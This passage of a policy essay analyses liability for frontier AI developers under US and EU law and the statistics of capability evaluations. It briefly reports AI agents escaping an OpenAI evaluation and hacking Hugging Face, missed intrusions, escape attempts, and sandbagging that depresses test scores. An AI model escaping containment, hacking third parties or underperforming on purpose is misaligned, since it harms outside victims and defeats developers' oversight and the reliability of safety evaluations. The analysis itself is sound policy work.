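The $1 million penalty is also small. It is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can incur it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them. A negligence suit is probably the larger financial threat, since SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact and victims could use an unreasonable safety claim as evidence. The California Legislature also wrote in its findings that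 safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is very close to what the Fifth Circuit required of asbestos manufacturers.

New York's original clause followed the first view. Under its "knowingly" test, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, so a developer whose staff sincerely believed the results of poor tests would not have been liable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The new clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same ban and the same exemption as California's.

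The amendment made false statements easier to prove but weakened the act in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes the tenfold cut in penalties. The amendment also removed a rule barring large developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That rule matched the second view more closely than any that survives in either state, because it applied to the decision to release, whatever the developer said about the model.

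The attorney general should be able to enforce the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk against large developers, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) refers to the whole subdivision that contains the ban. Davis Polk reads the final act as providing no way to enforce the ban, which is right for smaller developers.

The same act uses constructive knowledge in its deadline for reporting serious incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The 72 hours can therefore start before anyone at the company has concluded that an incident occurred. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when they knew.

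### Negligence under the EU's AI Act

European law applies a similar standard to the testing itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks this or another relevant rule "intentionally or negligently". It would not have to show that anyone at the company knew of a danger, or wait for the model to cause harm. It could fine a company for using outdated tests if a careful company would have used better ones. Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information.

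These fines could be far larger than the American penalties. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, when it also gained the power to inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Days earlier, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer further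 questions about Article 55. These requests are an early step. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond, so it may be some time before anyone learns what "negligently" means for a capability evaluation.

### Is there a standard to apply?

The main objection to the second view, and a point in favour of the first, is that there is no settled standard of testing. Developers can always try further ways to elicit a model's abilities, so after an attack an expert witness could nearly always name a prompt, a tool or a training method that would have revealed the model's ability. If juries always accepted such testimony, developers would be liable however carefully they had tested, and the second view would become strict liability without any legislature choosing it. SB 53 gives courts little help because it does not prescribe what a developer's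 tests must contain.

Supporters can reply that courts usually have to build a standard from industry custom, companies' own commitments and technical standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts already treat a failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most leading developers test a version of their model that does not refuse requests, a developer that skips this test will need a good reason.

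But custom is a poor guide when a whole industry is careless. No asbestos manufacturer in *Borel* had tested its products on insulation workers, so a defence based on custom would have excused them all. Judge Hand dealt with the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios to receive weather reports had lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". Courts should therefore treat custom among AI developers as a minimum standard.

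Published frameworks are more specific. A company that has promised to test its models with expert attackers would struggle to persuade a jury that such tests are unnecessary. But companies may respond by promising less. California and New York limit this a little by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. A claimant could also compare a vague framework with those of the company's competitors.

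Technical standards would be better still, because no single developer writes them. Both states require a large developer's framework to explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but neither requires any particular one. In Europe, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code of practice when setting a fine. A company that had signed the code could not easily call the code's approach to elicitation unreasonable. Following a standard would not guarantee a developer protection from a lawsuit, since courts usually regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient.

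The reply works well for clear failures. A developer that ran no biology tests at all, or ignored an inexpensive and widely known method, would fail any plausible standard. But a court could not determine from custom and frameworks whether a developer that spent four weeks on elicitation should have spent five. The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof. Claimants normally have it in a negligence case, so the developer would win if the evidence were evenly balanced. The Fifth Circuit's approach, which made each manufacturer justify its own testing, seems better suited to AI, because the developer holds the test logs and knows why it stopped testing.

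Even a perfectly clear standard would leave some victims without compensation. If no method available at a model's release could have revealed a dangerous ability, a developer that had tested carefully would owe nothing to the people harmed as a result.

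## The third view: make liability independent of what the developer knew

Supporters of the third view would compensate even people harmed by an ability that no available test could have revealed. They would rather courts not decide what a developer knew or should have known, because courts will often get the answer wrong.

Suppose 100 developers face lawsuits and 20 of them knew their models were dangerous. A court that interprets the evidence correctly three times out of four would identify 15 of the 20, but it would also conclude that 20 of the other 80 had known. More than half of its 35 findings of knowledge would be wrong. Demanding stronger proof would reduce these mistakes, but more of the developers who did know would escape liability. Nobody knows how accurate courts would be, but they would be working from test results that the developer's own experts may have disagreed about.

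A developer may not know what its model has already done. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found three intrusions it had missed.

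Legislators could instead base liability on the harm itself, on a company's failure to prevent it, or on its failure to undergo a required audit.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The House of Lords accepted a rule of this kind in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, had hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself. He still had to pay, because a person who collects something dangerous on their land "must keep it in at his peril".

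Most American states have a similar rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. The court considers the risks of the activity in general, so a claimant does not have to show what the developer knew about a particular model.

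Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI should qualify, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Porcaro relies on the companies' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that their safeguards are imperfect. Strict liability would also spare juries from working through new research to decide what reasonable care required.

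A court might decline to hold AI developers strictly liable. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic, flammable chemical through the Chicago area in a railway car that leaked. Careful handling would have prevented the leak, so Posner thought negligence law was enough. An AI company could argue that careful testing and good safeguards would also prevent most harm. However, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which suggests that some risk remains after careful testing.

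The requirement that the activity not be in common use is probably easier to meet, because many people use AI models but very few companies train the most capable ones. The requirement of physical harm could be a bigger obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to activities that threaten injury or property damage, whereas many cyberattacks cause only financial loss or expose data.

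A criminal's involvement would not necessarily protect the developer. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, reasoning that it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence and that an explosion was the danger the site had posed. A court could reason the same way about a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, though another court might regard the terrorist's decision as the real cause.

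*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains a model bill under which a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. Some of these thresholds are the same as in Illinois SB 3444, but this bill would make even a careful developer pay. It would be no defence that the model "acted on its own". However, a company that publishes its model's weights would owe compensation only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release.

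A strict liability rule must also specify who pays. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task may all share responsibility. The institute's bill places strict liability on frontier developers alone and voids contracts that pass the cost to others. That is sensible when the harm comes from abilities that only the developer can test properly, but less so when a business removed the safeguards.

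US Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could win even against a developer that took reasonable care. An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, included a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and also allowed strict liability claims against developers, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, republished by Mondaq).

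A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is less strict. It would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). But Hawley planned for it to cover "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), while Stanciuc describes it as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. These tests differ because a developer can fail to set reasonable limits without being reckless, but a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable under either. At Hawley's hearing, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

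The Trump administration also favours liability, at least in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was defending existing law against proposals for new rules, although his words sound like support for strict liability. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage an AI agent causes.

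### Failing to prevent harm

British law offers a model for criminal penalties. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, whether or not its directors knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud, with a defence of "reasonable" procedures.

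The defence can be hard to meet. At Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company in London, a new chief executive discovered that a senior colleague had arranged bribes to win contracts. The chief executive introduced an anti-bribery policy and reported the bribes to the authorities. Prosecutors still charged the company, which argued that a firm of about 30 people did not need elaborate procedures. A jury convicted it in 2018. The company was dormant by then, so the judge imposed no punishment.

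Slabe's proposed offence for AI follows the British fraud law. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover a case like the Hugging Face hack. The jury would then convict unless the company proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe compares this to a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and defends the reversal on the grounds that the company holds the evidence. American prosecutors must normally prove every element of a crime, but in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court let states make defendants prove certain defences.

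Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation but rejects it for serious crimes. Convicting a company that could show it had done everything right would weaken the public condemnation that a conviction expresses.

What the company knew would still matter in these trials. Whether its precautions were reasonable depends partly on the warnings it had received, so a company whose evaluators had reported escape attempts would need stronger barriers than one with no such reports. As in a negligence case, the jury would have no settled testing standards to apply, but the company would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

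### A duty to undergo an audit

Proving that a company skipped an audit is much easier than proving that it knew of a danger. A regulator can check whether an independent auditor examined the company, and can act before anyone is hurt. Illinois took this approach in SB 315, the audit law it adopted in July. SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported earlier in the year, relied on published safety plans and incident reports. As Munis describes it, that bill also made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

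The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would require audits nationally. Large frontier developers that did not comply would face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte later introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would also require independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require testing before release.

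Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and who would run the safety tests was in dispute. If the duty covers only risks the developer knows about, courts will again have to decide what the developer knew. Any of these federal bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

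Proving that an audit took place does little to show how good it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it considers the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also warns that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. So a developer that gave its auditor a weakened model might well pass, and a law that penalised only missing audits would not apply to it.

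An audit requirement also provides no money for victims. One alternative in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) is to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for audits and disclosures. This seems a poor bargain for the public while auditors can verify so little.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems used over the internet, counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Models already on the market, such as GPT-6 Astra, stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

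The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A dangerous ability would not always be a defect, since security professionals may want a model that can find software flaws. A claimant would have a better case if the safeguards had failed, or if the model had attacked someone without being told to.

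If an AI agent, acting on its own, disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of autonomous hacking, once the patient's family presents a plausible claim. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court will presume that the model was defective. It will also presume a defect if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the death. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect or the causal link, the family needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

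The developer can also escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that an earlier version of this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the producer knew. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's adviser described research published only in Chinese in a regional journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly have known about.

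This defence is harder to establish than reasonable care. If a published elicitation method would have revealed the danger to the hospital, the developer cannot rely on the defence, even if nobody on its staff had heard of the method and using it would have been extremely expensive. If the developer keeps control of the model after release, such as by updating it, what became discoverable during that time also counts. Ambiguous test results would tend to hurt the developer, because it has to prove that discovery was impossible.

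But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for property they used only for work. The preamble also states that information is not a product, so a developer whose model explained how to make a pathogen might argue that the information, rather than a defect in the software, caused the harm.

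### Objections to liability without fault

Strict liability might discourage companies from releasing models that would do more good than harm. A developer would pay for disasters but could not charge for every benefit, such as a medical discovery that other companies exploit. Slabe observes that strict liability usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI's benefits are very broad. Some senators at Hawley's hearing also worried about falling behind China. Supporters can reply that a rule limited to catastrophes would leave most uses of AI alone, and that legislators could subsidise valuable research instead of leaving victims to bear the losses. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on legislators providing the subsidy.

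Some losses would also be too large for any developer to pay. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, the victims would recover at most 5% of their losses, and the unpaid $950 billion would give the company no reason to be more careful. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters. The US nuclear industry goes further under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines insurance for each site with a pool that all reactor operators must pay into after a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that amount.

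Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of an unpayable catastrophe when they cause a smaller incident that they can pay for. In simplified form, the extra charge would be

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of smaller incident

Suppose a release has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million incident. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. If the smaller incident happened, the developer would owe that amount divided by the incident's 1-in-100 probability, or $10 billion, in punitive damages, plus $100 million in compensation. American courts would probably resist a punitive award 100 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

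Another objection, on moral grounds, is that a developer that hid alarming results would owe its victims the same compensation as one that tested thoroughly and was unlucky. Supporters answer that other parts of the law can still treat the two differently. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, would leave negligence and other existing claims in place. But someone would have to discover the concealment first, and victims who could win without proving it would have less reason to search the company's files.

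What the developer knew would also matter when courts set punitive damages. Weil would drop the usual requirement of a guilty state of mind, but the formula for the award still depends on the chance of a catastrophe, and the best evidence of that would often be the developer's own evaluations. If those results pointed to a 1-in-1,000 chance instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would be 100 times larger. Lawyers would therefore argue over the same ambiguous scores, although the victims' compensation would no longer depend on how the scores were interpreted.

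## How much a noisy test score can tell a developer

Take a developer that regards a model as dangerous if it can complete at least 50% of tasks of a certain kind, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The developer sets the model 40 of these tasks, and the model solves 16. The score of 40% is below the danger line. What matters, though, is the model's true success rate, meaning the share it would solve if the developer could set it every possible task of that kind. A score on 40 tasks can be a long way from the true rate. (Where to draw the line is a separate dispute, so assume that 50% is right.)

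Developers have often published scores with no indication of this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that the industry's habit was to put the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be luck. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, proposed treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Evaluators can then use the standard formula for the error in a percentage:

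standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 16 out of 40, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 25% to 55%.

This formula can be misleading for small tests, which are common where experts have to write the tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves none of the 40 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the model never succeeds. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in that case runs from 0 to about 9%. For 16 out of 40, the Wilson interval is 26% to 55%.

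So the test has not ruled out a true rate of 50%. A model at exactly 50% would solve 16 or fewer of the 40 tasks about 13 times in 100. If the developer had set 400 tasks and the model had solved 160, the interval would have been 35% to 45%, and the developer could have been fairly confident that the model was below the line.

### Errors beyond the number of tasks

The interval of 26% to 55% accounts only for chance in which 40 independent tasks the developer chose and in how the model performed on them. Real tests have other sources of error, some larger.

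Tasks often come in families, and a model that can do one member of a family can usually do the others. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage. Suppose the developer's 40 tasks are four versions each of ten problems, and the model always solves either all four versions or none. The developer then has only ten independent results, and the interval widens to between 17% and 69%.

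METR's measurements of "time horizons" show how much the choice of tasks can matter. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, according to Understanding AI. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, METR (2026) reported in March. Nearly all of that change came from one small group of machine learning tasks. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve. METR staff describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model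 capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, settings and software ten times each on the same 500 programming problems. The best and worst runs of a single combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers did not remove the variation. The score on a 40-task test would vary more, by roughly two tasks in a typical run if the tasks behaved like these.

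This variation also makes "50% success" ambiguous. One of the models solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. It would exceed a 50% danger threshold for an attacker who can try five times and recognise a success, but fall well below it for one with a single attempt.

A model's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tests vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one model produced almost the same overall score, but on 16 of the 32 test cases the model passed in some runs and failed in others. This variation matters for dangerous capabilities because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, completing a task is conclusive evidence that a model can do it, whereas failing is much weaker evidence that it cannot. A developer whose model built a working cyberattack in one run out of five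 knows that the model can build that attack, whatever its average score.

Repeating a test reduces the error from run-to-run variation but not the error from the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. By running the same 40 tasks a thousand times, the developer could learn the model's accuracy on those tasks almost exactly and still be quite uncertain about its accuracy across all similar tasks, which is the better guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

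*Grading mistakes.* In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) investigated an AI agent that had done badly on a test of changing airline bookings. The software graded only conversations that ended in certain ways. About half of the agent's attempts ended differently, and the system stored them as failures without grading them. When Liu graded them under the test's own rules, the agent's success rate on the relevant tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Nobody could have seen the mistake from the score alone, because 30% is a plausible result.

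Such faults seem to be common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten tests of AI agents and found that seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed scoring. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), broken checks in one section of a computer-use test made agents' performance look 28% worse than it was. Faults can also make a model look better than it is, particularly when another AI model does the grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that AI graders wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed attempts at tasks no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% when at least one other agent had solved the task. The graders were most likely to accept the strongest agent's failures.

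The 40 tasks are proxies for the real threat. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a low score is reassuring only if failing the test means failing at the dangerous activity. A model that is poor at troubleshooting a laboratory procedure could still help an attacker who can avoid that procedure by using a different method. Measured ability also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. An interval calculated from the 40 scores cannot account for a badly chosen proxy.

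All of this assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Weak elicitation or sandbagging would make the score too low for reasons other than chance.

### How far a score should change the developer's mind

An interval gives the range of true rates that fit the score reasonably well, but a court would want to know how strongly the score should have made the developer believe that the model was dangerous. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true.

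To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model's true rate is either 50%, which is dangerous, or 30%, which is not. The likelihood ratio for 16 successes and 24 failures is

(0.5 ÷ 0.3)^16 × (0.5 ÷ 0.7)^24 ≈ 1.1

The result is therefore only about 1.1 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the developer previously put the chance of danger at 30%, the odds were 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.1 gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32%. The result from 40 expert-written tasks thus raises the developer's estimate by two percentage points.

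Other scores would have been much more informative:

| Tasks solved out of 40 | Likelihood ratio, 50% against 30% | Probability of danger, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 14 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 18 | 6 | 72% |
| 20 | 33 | 93% |
| 24 | 970 | 99.8% |

Each additional success multiplies the ratio by 7/3, so small errors can change the probability a lot near the middle of the table. If a software fault had made the grader fail the model on two tasks it had solved, the correct probability would be 72% instead of 32%. The run-to-run variation described above is also about two tasks.

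The figures at the bottom of the table depend heavily on the tasks being independent. If the 40 tasks were really ten problems in four versions, 24 successes would amount to six out of ten. The ratio would fall from 970 to less than 6, and the probability of danger from 99.8% to about 70%.

The probability also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A claimant's expert might compare 50% with a safe rate of 20%, in which case 16 out of 40 favours danger by 29 to 1 and the probability rises to 93%. The developer's expert might choose a safe rate of 40%, and the same score would then reduce the probability to 16%. Both calculations would be correct, so a court should ask what success rate the developer expected from a safe model before it saw the score. Either side can choose a convenient comparison afterwards.

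What a developer should believe after the test also depends on its starting probability. With a score of 16, a developer that began at 5% should end at about 5.5%, and one that began at 60% should end at about 62%. Almost everything either developer believes about the danger comes from other evidence, such as the previous model's results, other tests or the opinions of its biologists. A claimant trying to prove what the developer believed would learn little from the score and should look for that other evidence.

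### What 16 or 24 successes would let the developer know

With 16 successes, the developer does not have actual knowledge that the model is dangerous, because it should still think the model is probably not dangerous. It does know there is about a one-in-three chance of danger. That can be enough for recklessness but is too low for wilful blindness, even if an executive cancelled a larger test purely to avoid an awkward answer. An inconclusive test can therefore protect a developer that would rather not know whether its model is dangerous.

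Negligence law gives a developer less protection. A careful developer that got an inconclusive result about a potential catastrophe would probably run more tasks if it could. A model with a true rate of 50% would very probably score between 45% and 55% on 400 tasks, and a court could treat the developer as having known what such a test would have shown. The developer might answer that 360 more expert-written tasks would have taken a year and cost millions of dollars. Under Hand's formula, that argument is much weaker if thousands of people could die.

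The developer could accurately publish that the test did not show that the model had reached the threshold. If it instead published that the model is below the threshold, it could lose California's exemption for sincere and reasonable statements, because a score of 16 out of 40 alone does not reasonably support that conclusion.

If the true success rate could only be 30% or 50%, a developer that saw 24 successes and understood the calculation would have trouble denying that it believed the model was dangerous. Cancelling a confirmatory test to avoid the answer would then look like wilful blindness, and selling the model with no new safeguards would look at least reckless. But a lawyer could point out that the true rate might also be 45%, and that 24 successes favour 50% over 45% by less than 3 to 1. This defence is sound but not very persuasive, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time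 is presumably almost as dangerous as one that succeeds 50% of the time. A better defence would be that the tasks were a poor proxy for the danger. The developer would then admit knowing that the model was good at troubleshooting questions, but deny knowing that it could help anyone make a pathogen.

Real developers can rarely put a number like 32% on their beliefs confidently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal information, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. If experts could not agree on an interpretation at the time, a court should hesitate to find that they all privately knew the answer.

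### Matrixx and statistical significance

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule like one a developer might propose, under which a result counts as a warning only if it is statistically significant. Statistically significant usually means that a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Between 1999 and 2004, doctors and customers told the company about users who had lost their sense of smell, and researchers presented a report on about ten such patients at a medical conference. The company kept predicting strong sales growth and did not mention these reports to investors. After a television programme covered the story, the share price fell by almost a quarter. Investors sued for securities fraud. Matrixx replied that the reports were too few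 to be statistically significant and therefore could not have been important to investors.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might do the same. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, does not wait for significance before warning the public about a drug. Sotomayor also wrote that companies need not disclose every complaint, because people who take a popular medicine sometimes fall ill for unrelated reasons. A court must consider "the source, content, and context of the reports".

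The Court reasoned similarly about the company's state of mind. Matrixx had issued a press release suggesting that studies had shown Zicam did not cause loss of smell, although it had done no studies on the question. The investors' allegations, if true, supported an inference that the company had kept quiet because it understood the likely effect on the market, rather than because it thought the reports were meaningless.

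*Matrixx* is a limited precedent because the Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and the issue was what investors would want to know, which is easier to establish than knowledge that a product is dangerous. But its reasoning suits capability evaluations well. The 95% interval for 24 out of 40 runs from 45% to 74%, so the score is not significantly above a 50% line. A developer that dismissed it for that reason would be ignoring a result 970 times as probable from a model at the line as from one at 30%. The 16-out-of-40 score is not significantly below the line either. A rule based on significance would have let the developer treat both scores as no warning, and it could do this more often with smaller tests.

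### Vioxx and a result with two explanations

A result can also be highly significant and still leave a company unsure whether its product is dangerous. The American drug company Merck faced this problem with its painkiller Vioxx. In a trial called VIGOR, published in 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, as Merck had hoped. But the published paper also reported that 0.4% of the Vioxx patients (17 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients (4 people). The paper left out three more Vioxx patients who had heart attacks, and including them made the totals 20 and 4. If the two drugs had been equally risky, a split at least that lopsided against Vioxx would have occurred less than once in 1,000 trials.

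Chance was therefore a poor explanation, but there were two others. Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them. The trial had no placebo group, so the results fitted both explanations about equally well (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Merck favoured the explanation that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does by making blood less likely to clot. It also cited other trials in which Vioxx patients had no more heart attacks than patients on a placebo.

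The naproxen explanation was possible but strained. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents roughly a third of non-fatal heart attacks in high-risk patients. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, had written in an internal email in March 2000 that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. In September 2001, the FDA told Merck that its promotional material was misleading because it presented the naproxen theory without explaining that the theory was hypothetical and that Vioxx itself might be the cause.

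The answer came from a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo to see whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims, without admitting fault.

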